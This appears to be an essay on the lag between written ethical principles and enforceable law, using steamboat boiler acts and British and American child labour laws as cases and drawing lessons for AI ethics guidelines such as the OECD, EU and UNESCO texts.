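# How long ethical principles took to become binding rules, and what that implies for AI

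## Principles, binding rules and the gap between them

An ethical principle for a technology is a written statement of how people ought to make or use it, with no penalty attached. A binding rule is one that a court or public authority can enforce. Principles often come first, and in factory labour, medicines, environmental protection and data protection, years or decades could pass before officials had the power and the means to check compliance and punish violations. The lag is this wait, counted from the day a body with some standing first put the principle in writing.

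Most written principles for artificial intelligence date from 2017 or later, and many of them are not yet binding. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that solves very hard problems does not qualify until it changes work, government or daily life on that scale. If principles usually take decades to become binding, and transformative AI arrives sooner, the AI principles may matter only as advice and not as law.

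### Principle, soft law and binding rule

Suppose a doctors' association declares the principle that nobody should have to breathe other people's smoke in a restaurant. Some years later, the health ministry publishes guidelines asking restaurants to keep half their tables smoke-free, and the restaurant trade copies the request into its code of conduct. The guidelines and the code are soft law. Owners know what the ministry and their colleagues expect. An owner who ignores the guidelines or the code may lose customers, but no court will impose a fine. Then parliament bans smoking in restaurants and sends out inspectors who can issue fines. The ban is a binding rule, and the lag runs from the doctors' declaration to the day the inspectors can start work.

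*Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) defines soft law for AI as any initiative that creates "substantive expectations" about how people should design and deploy the technology, but that government does not directly enforce. A document can be both a set of principles and soft law, because the first term describes its content and the second its legal standing. A note to the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), distinguishes Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted them, from Recommendations, which have no legal force. A Recommendation expresses a political commitment, and the OECD expects the governments that sign up to do their best to follow it. The OECD's AI principles are a Recommendation.

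Soft law can still be enforced when someone other than the state controls something people want. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* gives the example of stem cell research, where scientists who hope to publish in a top journal must show they followed the agreed research standards.

### The AI principle documents

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which has 5,720 signatures, was one of the earliest AI texts to gain wide support. It came out of a conference at Asilomar, California, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER, 2017) dates to early January 2017. Its 23 principles range from research funding to personal privacy, and the last five concern longer-term issues. The twenty-second calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems that improve or copy themselves in a way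 that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity.

An expert group set up by the European Commission published draft ethics guidelines for AI in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets out the group's seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. In July 2020 the group added a self-assessment checklist for developers.

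The OECD adopted its Recommendation on 22 May 2019 and calls it the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights (with fairness and privacy), transparency, safety, and accountability. The OECD now counts 47 adherents. UNESCO's General Conference adopted the much longer *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021. It covers policy on health, education, gender and the environment, and asks states to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis". Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues report in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) that 193 countries have signed it. They add that both recommendations primarily address governments, whereas an EU regulation such as the AI Act binds private companies directly.

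These texts had forerunners in robotics. *From Ethics to Law* (Chesterman, 2023) mentions a "roboethics" symposium in Sanremo in 2004 and a set of principles for robotics that two British research councils produced in 2010. Measuring from the British principles adds about seven years to every AI lag.

The number of such documents depends on what the reviewer counts. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 that contained ethical principles or guidelines, 88% of them issued after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) lists other reviews that covered 22, 47 and 70 guidelines, and Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues reviewed 200 in *Worldwide AI Ethics*. The largest count, 634, comes from Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant. *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence*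 (2021) mentions it alongside a catalogue of more than 150 frameworks by the organisation AlgorithmWatch. According to an account on the OECD's AI website, the count is so high because the team included every programme that met its definition of soft law, dealt with the governance or management of AI, and appeared by the end of 2019. Tech Monitor reported that about 90% of the programmes date from 2017 to 2019. The reviews overlap, so their counts can't be added together.

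On content, Jobin and colleagues sorted the principles in their 84 documents under eleven headings.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of what the heading covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (doing no harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
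| Privacy | 47 | personal information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, and only five appear in more than half. Documents that share a principle can also mean different things by it. Depending on the document, transparency means that developers should disclose their source code, the data they used, the limits of the system or who is responsible for it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. A legislator who wanted to make transparency a duty would have to choose among these.

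Chesterman finds six themes in virtually every document written since 2018: human control, transparency, safety, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy. "Virtually every" seems too strong, since privacy appears in only 47 of the 84 texts in one table, although that table also includes older texts. He also observes that accountability, non-discrimination and privacy largely require people who make or use AI to obey laws most jurisdictions already have, that safety resembles existing product liability, and that transparency and human control could restrict AI beyond existing law. If he is right, some AI principles were already partly binding when they were written, and a forecast that used a single lag for all of them would hide that.

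The Asilomar demand for control of self-improving systems is covered at most by general words like "safety" in the table's headings, the European group's seven requirements and the OECD's five principles. It is among the principles most relevant to transformative AI but starts with less institutional backing than fairness or privacy. Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*, on the review of 200 documents, reports that most of them described principles without calling for legally binding regulation.

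### Why law comes late

Technology changes faster than law, which people who study technology regulation call the "pacing problem". A legislature needs a majority, an agency has to consult before it issues a rule, and a court waits until somebody brings a case. Meanwhile, products change, so old rules fit them badly and some new products have no rules at all. Chesterman warns that regulators who aim at near-term threats can end up constantly trying to catch up. Soft law also becomes outdated. The OECD had to revise its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and the Recommendation as a whole in May 2024, partly because of generative AI.

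One response is to rely on soft law, which a body can issue and amend without waiting for a parliament. The Carnegie Council piece argues for this but also reports its main drawback, which is that about two-thirds of the 634 programmes had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised.

In 1980 David Collingridge, then at Aston University in Birmingham, described the dilemma that now bears his name. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify slowing it down. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is entrenched, and controlling it is expensive and slow. Chesterman illustrates this with cars. A British Royal Commission of 1906 studied their dangers and concluded that the main one was the dust they threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and attempts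 to cut them meet economic and political resistance.

The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma call for different remedies. A parliament that could pass a law in a week would have solved the pacing problem, but in 1906 it would still have passed a law about dust. Collingridge's dilemma is therefore a reason to expect a lag even when the legislature is fast and well-intentioned. Principles are easy to write early because they can be vague. Their drafters often keep them general so that they will fit technologies nobody has yet seen, but Chesterman notes that they may then give no useful guidance in a particular case. A binding rule has to be specific enough for a court to apply, and the knowledge needed to make it specific tends to arrive late.

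Collingridge put less hope in prediction than in flexible decisions that people can reverse when harm appears. Some AI principles follow this advice. The 2024 revision of the OECD text says that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Another response is the precautionary principle, which holds that when the consequences could be serious and the science is uncertain, people should take precautions first or refrain from the activity. Chesterman thinks that among the usual AI examples, only the danger of general AI turning on its makers truly fits, because both the nature and the probability of that risk are unknown. With self-driving cars, people understand the harm well and can weigh it against the harm that human drivers do. Yet in 2023 he could not point to any major jurisdiction that had banned research on general AI.

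### Mittelstadt's objection and the reply to it

Both problems explain why rules come late, but a more serious doubt is whether principles bring rules any closer. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, notes that AI ethics had settled on principles much like those of medical ethics. He argues that such principles shape conduct in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks.

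Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and owe patients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put the patient's interests first. A company that builds AI owes its fiduciary duty to its shareholders, so it has to weigh the interests of the people its system affects against profit. Over medicine's long history as a profession, scandals repeatedly forced it to spell out its obligations. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the effects of choices they made in training a model.

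His third point concerns how a principle such as "be fair" becomes a design requirement. Somebody has to pick a meaning of fairness, turn it into a norm for a certain kind of use, and turn the norm into a specification. Each step involves a choice that agreement on the word "fair" does not justify. Medicine has ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents for this work, whereas AI developers mostly do it as they see fit.

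Finally, medicine has stronger sanctions than software engineering. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and the patient can sue. In most countries a software engineer needs no licence, and professional bodies can do little more than expel a member, who can keep working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of research on unethical behaviour at work, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect. Codes worked where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) reports a similar result from an experiment with software developers. Researchers gave 63 students and 105 professionals dilemmas from software work, and found no evidence that the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics influenced their decisions.

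Mittelstadt also argues that when companies commit themselves to principles, they give policymakers a reason not to pursue new regulation. If so, principles would lengthen the wait for binding rules.

The reply is that principles can serve as drafts for later law. Mittelstadt grants that if a unified regulatory framework with clear duties towards users emerged from AI ethics, the approach could be called a success. In its preamble, UNESCO likewise says that ethical principles such as its own can help develop legal norms. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, who are otherwise scathing about AI guidelines, treat bioethics as the precedent, because its debates slowly reached legislatures and most places now forbid knowingly cloning a human being. In 2019 FERMA, a federation of European risk managers, wrote that the EU expert group's guidelines were not legally binding but could shape future legislation.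 Chesterman calls those guidelines a precursor of the draft AI Act of 2021.

The same public worry may produce both a principle and a later law that resembles it, so the resemblance does not prove that the principle caused the law. Borrowed wording is better evidence. The OECD reports that the European Union, the Council of Europe and the United States, among others, use its definition of an AI system in their legislative and regulatory frameworks and guidance. In 2019 Mittelstadt thought stronger legal and professional accountability was unlikely in the near term, but the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so he was too pessimistic about the law in at least one large jurisdiction.

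## Choosing the dates between which to measure

Measuring a lag first requires choosing one principle, one jurisdiction and four dates. The wording of the principle determines which laws count as fulfilling it. The jurisdiction matters because a rule can bind people in one country long before it binds them in another. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, a magazine history of steamboat disasters, mentions that in the early 1830s French law already required a meltable alloy safety device in every steamboat boiler. The United States then had no federal rule about boilers.

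In the restaurant example, the four dates are the doctors' declaration (statement), the vote in parliament (enactment), the first day of the smoking ban (application) and the day inspectors can issue fines (enforcement).

One reason to start at the statement date is that people wrote the text before they knew whether a law would follow. Another is that AI principles have statement dates too, so old and new cases can be measured from the same kind of event. But the lag will look too short if an earlier text lies forgotten in an archive, and too long if the first text came from a body nobody listened to.

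Legislatures record the enactment date to the day, so it is the easiest to find and to compare across countries. Measuring to this date shows how long political agreement took. But nobody has to change anything on that day, and the law may require little.

From the application date, people who carry on as before break the law. The date is usually written in the law itself. But one law can have several application dates, for different duties or places, and a duty can be legally in force while nobody checks whether people comply.

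People who write principles want conduct that doesn't depend on goodwill, and the enforcement date comes closest to marking when they get it. It is also the hardest date to establish, because officials can receive legal powers years before they receive staff, money or a usable test. British factory laws, for instance, had no government inspectors until 1833. The date of the first fine is an imperfect substitute, since a fine may come late simply because most people comply.

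### The American steamboat Acts

Suppose the principle is that a steamboat boiler should pass a test before it carries passengers, and the jurisdiction is the federal government of the United States. Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion came in June 1816, near Marietta, Ohio. In 1817 Philadelphia's city councils published the *Report of the joint committee appointed by the Select and Common Councils*. The committee could not say why boilers exploded, but it proposed requiring builders to test them, as gunsmiths tested gun barrels, and to fit two safety valves, one locked so that the crew could not tamper with it. The city sent the proposals to the state legislature, which ignored them.

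In 1824 the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines but dropped the idea. From 1830 the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew some up in a quarry, and in 1836 the Institute sent the House a report recommending inspections, minimum standards and penalties. According to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), opposition from the owners, disagreement about the causes of explosions, and doubts about its constitutional power to interfere with private property slowed Congress down.

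In April 1838 the river boat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. An Act of Congress of 7 July, "to provide for the better security of the lives" of steamboat passengers, made it unlawful to sail after 1 October without a new licence. The penalty was $500. Owners had to produce a certificate for the hull every year and one for the boilers every six months. But the Act did not define "safe". Inspectors only had to state whether, in their opinion, the boilers were "sound and fit for use". The local federal judge appointed the inspectors when an owner or captain applied, and the owner paid each of them $5 per inspection. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, call the system "rather toothless". Inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent, and even a careful inspection of a boiler was nearly useless without a pressure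 test.

The U.S. Congress enacted a much stricter law for passenger steamers on 30 August 1852. Inspectors had to test each boiler with pressurized water once a year, and had to test high-pressure boilers at one and a half times their working limit. They could also put one safety valve out of the crew's reach, as the Philadelphia panel had proposed 35 years earlier. The Treasury supplied their instruments and paid their salaries, which ranged from $200 a year in Vermont to $2,000 in New York and New Orleans. An inspector who took any other fee lost his post. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw them (Stein 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*). Appointments could begin at once, but most other provisions took effect on 1 January 1853 in nine southern and western districts, and on 1 March elsewhere.

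The third Act, the U.S. Congress's *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life* on steam vessels, followed on 28 February 1871. It put the inspectors under a single supervising inspector-general and gave safety rules written by the board of supervising inspectors "the force of law" once the Secretary of the Treasury approved them. The Act created a central inspection service in that sense, although Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008) and Langlois and colleagues date the Steamboat Inspection Service to 1852. The 1871 Act kept ten supervising inspectors already in office.

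The 1871 Act also extended the inspections to ferries, tugs and small canal steamers, which the 1852 Act had exempted, and to boats without passengers, which had stayed under the weak system of 1838. Its title refers to the security of "Life", whereas the earlier Acts used the phrase "the lives of passengers".

The table gives the lag in calendar years for each combination of start and Act.

| Start of the count | To the 1838 Act | To the 1852 Act | To the 1871 Act |
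|---|---|---|---|
| 1807, first commercially successful steamboat | 31 | 45 | 64 |
| 1816, first deadly boiler explosion | 22 | 36 | 55 |
| 1817, Philadelphia report | 21 | 35 | 54 |
| 1824, debate in the House | 14 | 28 | 47 |
| 1836, Franklin Institute report | 2 | 16 | 35 |

The choice of Act changes the answer by up to 33 years, whatever the starting date. If the principle is that boilers should be tested, the count can't end with the 1838 Act, which required no test. It ends in early 1853, when salaried officials with instruments and a defined test could refuse a boat its papers. That is about 36 years after the Philadelphia report. A forecaster who thinks a city council had no standing in a federal matter can start from 1836 instead, which gives a lag of about 17 years. If the principle is that everyone aboard any steam vessel should be protected, including deckhands on tugs, the count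 ends in 1871. *Blood and Steam* (White 2019) similarly describes the 1838 Act as the start of a forty-year regulatory journey.

Accident figures can be used to check the end date. Langlois and colleagues estimated explosions and deaths per million person-miles on the western rivers for each year from 1825 to 1860, and looked for a break in the trend after each Act. They found no measurable effect of the 1838 Act and a clear effect of the 1852 Act. In 1853 there were 0.0022 explosions per million person-miles, compared with 0.0095 predicted from the earlier trend. In 1860 the rate was again 0.0022, compared with a predicted 0.0037. When they moved the break back to 1850 or 1848, they found no significant effect.

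A drop in accidents supports an enforcement date but does not prove it. Explosions per person-mile had already fallen about tenfold between 1825 and 1852, and better pumps and water gauges spread shortly before the second Act, so better engineering may explain part of the drop. Officials can also enforce a rule well and still fail to prevent the harm.

The wait for the 1852 Act would also look far shorter if measured from a trigger event. On 28 July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson after racing a rival boat, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed the Act 33 days later, but that figure leaves out nearly all of the wait. Congress had already modified the 1838 Act in 1843. Members then introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *A Bill To amend an act* in January 1844, and a committee reported *A Bill Supplementary to an act* in February 1848. The *Henry Clay* was also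 not the only trigger. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* lists seven boiler explosions, with more than 700 deaths, in the eight months before the Act. The *Moselle* explosion is an equally poor starting point for the 1838 Act. Congress passed that Act 73 days after the explosion, but the Senate had passed its bill in January, three months before the explosion.

### Counting from the invention or the first harm

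Many accounts of slow regulation measure from the technology and ignore principles. *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]* defines regulatory lag as the time between a technology becoming feasible and regulation reacting to it. Its estimates are about 30 years for computer hacking, more than 5 for high-frequency trading (automated trading in fractions of a second) and more than 6 for self-driving cars.

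The count for hacking starts in the mid-1960s, when enthusiasts learned to make free telephone calls by imitating the network's tones. It could end with either of two federal laws, one from the mid-1980s and one from 1987, or with Operation Sundevil, the 1990 crackdown usually thought to have begun serious enforcement. These dates give 20 to 25 years. To reach 30, the count has to run to about 1995, the year the notes give for the fine that ended Julian Assange's hacking case, which was in Australia rather than the United States.

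High-frequency trading became possible in 1998, stayed marginal until 2005 and became controversial after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index was at one point down more than 9%. The United States had still passed no law on it by June 2013, so "more than" is the right way to report the lag. The figure of 5 years is odd, though, because by then 8 years had passed since 2005 and 15 since 1998. Thirty-five days after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, published new rules for halting trade in single shares. In the notes, these rules count as too slight to end the lag. A forecaster who accepted them and measured from the crash would get a lag almost identical to that of the *Henry Clay*.

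For self-driving cars, the starting date is 2005, when several vehicles completed a course set by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The end date is 2011, when Nevada passed a law directing its motor vehicle department to write rules for testing and licensing such cars. Google had urged Nevada to pass the law, which was closer to permission than to restraint. The notes use a separate term, "regulatory delay", for the wait for permission. Who pays after an accident remained unsettled.

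None of these counts starts from a written principle, so they don't measure how long a principle takes to become binding. A count from a technology's invention includes years when it hurt nobody, or when nobody knew what to demand. A count from the first harm measures how quickly people react to damage.

For steamboats, the first harm and the first principle were only a year apart. With AI, the principle can come before the harm. The Asilomar AI Principles called for strict control of self-improving systems before any such system had hurt anyone, so a count from the first harm could not have started in 2017. A forecaster who adds the 30 years for hacking to 2017 confuses the lag from first harm with the lag from first principle. A 2026 study of AI rules counts from a third starting point, the announcement of a new capability.

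### Measures proposed for robots

Embodied AI is AI in machines that act physically, such as warehouse vehicles and humanoid robots. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) starts counting when companies begin using such machines and divides the wait into three lags.

| Lag | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | a change in deployment or in workers' tasks | reliable public information about it |
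| Institutional | a verified signal of the change | a substantive response by an institution |
| Distributive | measurable effects on wages, hours or regional jobs | support that reaches the workers or regions affected |

The lag ends with a substantive response, which is one that changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Liu wants researchers to report coverage alongside the lag, for example the share of deployments that companies must disclose in a standard form. Otherwise a government that responds quickly to the few robots it knows about would look quick overall. In the steamboat case, the lag is 19 years shorter if measured to the 1852 Act rather than the 1871 Act, but the 1852 Act left out ferries and tugs.

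Liu also sketches a possible signal for a warehouse. A review would start if the operating hours of autonomous machines rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. These thresholds are illustrative, and Liu leaves testing them to future pilot projects.

Liu's definition of a substantive response excludes mere talk but counts reviews. By analogy, the inquiry into boilers that Congress ordered from the Treasury in 1830 might have ended the institutional lag 22 years before anyone had to test a boiler. Liu's measure is therefore useful for finding out whether a government has begun to respond to a problem, but it sets too early an end date for a forecast about binding rules.

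### Errors in dating and how to recognise them

One error is to choose the start date after learning the outcome. One sign of this is a count that starts from a text that is famous because a law followed it. The Franklin Institute's report looks like the natural start of the steamboat case because Congress acted two years later, while the Philadelphia report is easy to overlook because nothing came of it. Another sign is a date chosen for a reason that would not apply to the next case, as when one count starts at an invention and another at a scandal. The remedy is to write down the rule for choosing dates before looking up the laws, and to also publish the lag from the second-choice date.

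Counting a weak first law as success understates the lag, by about 15 years in the steamboat case. Some signs of a weak law are in the statute, such as an undefined key term or inspectors who depend on fees from the people they inspect. Others appear later, when the harm continues on its old trend and legislators try to amend the law within a few years, as they did with the steamboat law in 1843, 1844 and 1848.

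The match between principle and law can also be too loose. The 1838 Act required steamboats to carry signal lights at night, with a penalty of $200. If the principle is only that steamboats should be safe, a forecaster could call it binding from that year, although boilers kept bursting. A forecaster can detect a loose match by looking for conduct that the principle condemns but the law allows. For example, after 1852 a tug could still sail with a boiler that nobody had tested under pressure.

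Among the AI principles, this mistake is easiest to make with transparency, because its meaning varies so much from document to document. If a law only requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines, the forecaster should time that duty separately, starting from the first text that called for it, and record the wider principle as an unfinished case.

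## Labour: limits on children's work in factories

The first British cotton mills stood beside rivers, often far from any town, and many owners made up for the shortage of workers by taking on parish apprentices. These were pauper children whom a parish signed over to an employer, who fed and housed them but paid no wages. The economic historian Tuttle cites a conservative estimate that they made up a third of the workforce in country mills around 1784. The principle in this case is that children in factories should not work at night or work excessively long days.

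### From the Radcliffe fever to the 1833 Act

In 1784 a fever spread through the cotton works at Radcliffe, near Manchester, and the county magistrates asked a group of Manchester doctors to investigate. The doctors, among them Thomas Percival, could not tell where the fever had come from, but they wrote that confinement and long hours had made it worse for the young. They recommended a longer midday break and an earlier finish for everyone in the mills, and called both essential for children under fourteen. The magistrates had the doctors' letter printed and resolved to refuse any parish apprenticeship to a mill where children worked at night or for more than ten hours a day. The resolution covered only apprentices whose papers came before those magistrates, but Hutchins and Harrison, in *A History of Factory Legislation*, call it apparently the earliest attempt by a public body to limit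 children's hours.

Other epidemics followed, and in 1795 Percival and his colleagues formed the Manchester Board of Health. In resolutions dated 25 January 1796, the Board condemned night work and long days for children. It also proposed asking Parliament, if other methods failed, for "a general system of laws" to govern all such factories.

Sir Robert Peel, a Member of Parliament who owned the Radcliffe works, introduced the first Act in 1802. It met little opposition because Parliament had regulated apprenticeship for centuries. The *Factory Act 1802* limited apprentices to twelve hours' work a day, excluding meals, and phased out their night work by June 1804. Britain thus had a statute six years after the resolutions, but its limit on hours did not cover children who were not apprentices.

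This Act failed even though its inspectors, called visitors, could enter a mill whenever it was at work. Magistrates in each county had to appoint two visitors a year, normally a magistrate and a clergyman. The fine for obstructing them was £5 to £10, more than the £2 to £5 for breaking the Act itself. But the visitors were unpaid, and nobody in London checked whether they went. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, many counties appointed visitors at first, but appointments then tailed off, those in post rarely reported, and more and more owners failed to register their mills. Peel was one of the few who went on registering.

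Steam engines meanwhile allowed owners to build in towns and hire local children. In 1819 a Bolton magistrate told a House of Lords committee that 29 mills had 98 apprentices and about 900 children under 14.

The Act of 1819 covered all children in cotton mills. It barred those under nine and limited those under sixteen to twelve hours a day. The mill owner Robert Owen had drafted a stronger bill in 1815, with paid inspectors who could demand admission at any time, but Parliament left the inspectors out. Magistrates could send someone into a mill only after two witnesses had sworn that the owner was breaking the law, and a worker who testified presumably risked dismissal. By 1825 there had been two prosecutions. Parliament barred mill owners and their fathers and sons from hearing factory cases as magistrates that year, and barred their brothers in 1831.

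In 1832 the MP Michael Sadler proposed a ten-hour day for everyone under eighteen in all textile mills. The House of Commons sent the bill to a committee chaired by Sadler. According to The Peel Web, a history website, the committee's report of August 1832 "revealed extremely poor conditions". The report was partisan. Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, points to evidence that the witnesses were selected and coached, and notes that even Friedrich Engels rejected the report as biased. Sadler lost his seat that December. Lord Ashley reintroduced the bill, and opponents secured a Royal Commission to investigate again. The commissioners also found the children's hours too long and recommended government inspectors. Parliament passed the government's own bill on 29 August 1833, a year after Sadler's report.

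The *Factories Act 1833* covered most textile mills. From 1 January 1834, nobody under eighteen could work in them at night or for more than twelve hours a day, and only silk mills could employ children under nine. Children under thirteen could work at most nine hours a day and 48 hours a week, and had to spend two hours at school six days a week. The limits on their hours took effect in three steps and did not cover twelve-year-olds until the end of February 1836.

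The Act put four inspectors in charge of enforcing it. An inspector could enter any working mill by day or night, question people on oath, and order the owner to keep registers and send in information. He could issue rules that bound every owner. He could also try offenders himself, relying if necessary on what he had seen, and fine them £1 to £20. Offenders had almost no right of appeal. Twice a year he reported to a minister. Parliament later decided this was too much power for one official, and in 1844 it took away the inspectors' power to make rules and judge cases.

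The inspectors had too few resources to make full use of their powers. There were 4,000 mills, according to UK Parliament's account of the Act, so an inspector who visited one every working day would have needed more than three years to see his share of them. Inspectors could have assistants, but the assistants had no right to enter the rooms where manufacturing took place. Machines ran for longer than a child could legally work, and inspectors found it practically impossible to check how long any one child had stayed, according to the economic history *The Industrial Revolution*. England had no civil register of births until 1837, so a surgeon judged a child's age from the child's strength and appearance.

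The table gives the lag in calendar years from each of the two Manchester texts.

| Start of the count | To the 1802 Act | To the 1819 Act | To the 1833 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1784, the doctors' letter | 18 | 35 | 49 |
| 1796, the Board of Health's resolutions | 6 | 23 | 37 |

The count here starts in 1796, when the Board addressed factories in general and asked for laws. It could also start with the letter of 1784, which already asked for shorter hours, but that letter answered a question about one outbreak. Counting from 1796, it took 6 years to get a statute, in 1802, and 37 years to get officials who could enforce one, in 1833. According to Nardinelli, the inspectors did not begin to enforce the 1833 Act until after a factory census in 1835, which would make the lag at least 39 years.

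### The climbing boys

Chimney sweeps sent small boys, some as young as four, up flues to scrape off the soot. The Act of 1788, which Tuttle calls Britain's first labour law to protect children from poor working conditions, set a minimum age of eight for sweeps' apprentices, but no official had the job of checking that sweeps obeyed it.

In 1817 a House of Commons committee recommended that boys stop climbing chimneys altogether. The House of Lords rejected a bill to ban the practice in 1819. One objection was that nobody could clean the crooked flues of old houses any other way. Parliament passed "much more stringent rules" in 1834, and in 1840 it forbade anyone under 21 to climb a flue. Many sweeps and householders ignored the ban, and magistrates were reluctant to convict. An Act of 1864 raised the penalties and added prison with hard labour but, like the earlier laws, it appointed nobody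 to look for offenders.

In February 1875 a boy named George Brewster died after his master sent him up a flue at an asylum near Cambridge. The master went to prison for manslaughter. Later that year Parliament required every sweep to hold a police certificate, renewable each year, which meant that a sweep who broke the law could lose his livelihood. It also made the police responsible for enforcing the earlier Acts.

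This licensing law came 87 years after the first statute, but that interval covers two principles, because the 1788 Act tried to make climbing less harmful and the later Acts tried to end it. The principle that no child should climb took 58 years, counting from the committee of 1817 to the licensing law, and 35 of those years came after Parliament had enacted the ban. A forecaster who stopped counting at enactment would have recorded only 23 years.

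Limits on children's work were easier to enforce in factories than in chimney sweeping. A mill was a large building with a known owner, and an inspector could expect to find the children inside. A sweep's boy spent only a short time in a private chimney, and the only witness might be the householder, who wanted it swept. Licensing sweeps worked around this problem by giving the police some power over a master even if they did not catch his boy in the flue.

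### The United States: a law that the courts removed

American states regulated child labour long before the federal government did. In 1842, Massachusetts limited factory work by children under twelve to ten hours a day. But state legislatures knew that manufacturers in strict states had to compete with those in lax ones. Reformers founded the National Child Labor Committee in New York in 1904, and for most of its first decade it worked mainly for better state laws. The count below starts in 1904, taken as the date the principle was stated, and ends with federal law.

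The Keating–Owen Act of 1 September 1916 used Congress's power over trade between states to restrict child labour indirectly. It banned from interstate trade the products of factories that employed children under 14, or that had children of 14 and 15 work at night or for more than eight hours a day. The law took effect on 1 September 1917, which gave manufacturers a year to prepare.

Roland Dagenhart, whose two sons worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued to keep them there. On 3 June 1918, nine months after the federal law took effect, the Supreme Court decided *Hammer v. Dagenhart* in his favour by five votes to four. The majority held that Congress could regulate trade between states, but that only the states could regulate the making of goods, and that the cotton cloth itself was harmless. The dissenters replied that Congress could decide what crossed state lines, whatever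 effect this had inside a state.

Congress tried again in 1919 with a tax of 10% on the profits of firms that employed children below the same age limits. In 1922 the Court struck that down as well, because it considered the tax a penalty in disguise. To get round the Court, Congress approved a constitutional amendment in June 1924 that would have let it regulate the work of anyone under 18. The amendment needed 36 of the 48 states, but only 28 had ratified it by 1937. Manufacturers and farm organisations campaigned against it, and some Catholic leaders feared that the federal government would gain control over how children were raised.

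The Fair Labor Standards Act of 25 June 1938 used the same method as the Keating-Owen Act of 1916. It banned interstate shipments from businesses that used "oppressive child labor", which for most jobs meant workers under 16. In February 1941 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the 1938 Act in *United States v. Darby*, a case about the wages and hours of lumber workers. It also expressly overruled *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, the 1918 decision that had struck down the 1916 law. By then President Roosevelt had appointed most of the justices.

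| End of the count | Years from 1904 |
|---|---|
| 1916, first federal law | 12 |
| 1917, first law applies | 13 |
| 1938, Fair Labor Standards Act | 34 |
| 1941, approval by the Supreme Court | 37 |

Federal officials inspected factories for nine months in 1917 and 1918, so the lag was 13 years if any period of enforcement counts. It is more sensible to require that the rule survive, which moves the end date to 1938, or to 1941 on a more cautious count. With either date, the courts added more than twenty years to a process that the legislature had already completed once. British reformers did not face this obstacle, because no British court could strike down an Act of Parliament. The British and American lags can both come to 37 years, but this is a coincidence, since the British delay came mostly from enforcement and the American one mostly from constitutional law.

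The Act of 1938 also fell short of a general principle against child labour. It exempted most farm work outside school hours, and farms employed a large share of the country's working children.

### Whether the laws reduced child labour

Historians still disagree about how much difference the British Acts made. Nardinelli argued that children's share of the textile workforce had begun to fall early in the nineteenth century, before the first effective Act, and that higher family incomes and better machinery were the main causes. On this view, the Factory Acts sped up an existing decline.

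The figures come largely from factory inspectors and parliamentary inquiries. The number of children under 13 in textile factories fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838, and their share of the workforce fell from 15.9% to 7.9%. By 1850 it was 6.8%. An older calculation by S. J. Chapman, which Tuttle reports, shows a similar fall, from 13.4% in 1835 to 4.7% in 1838 and 4.6% in 1850, but then a rise to 10.4% in 1869, more than thirty years after inspectors began work.

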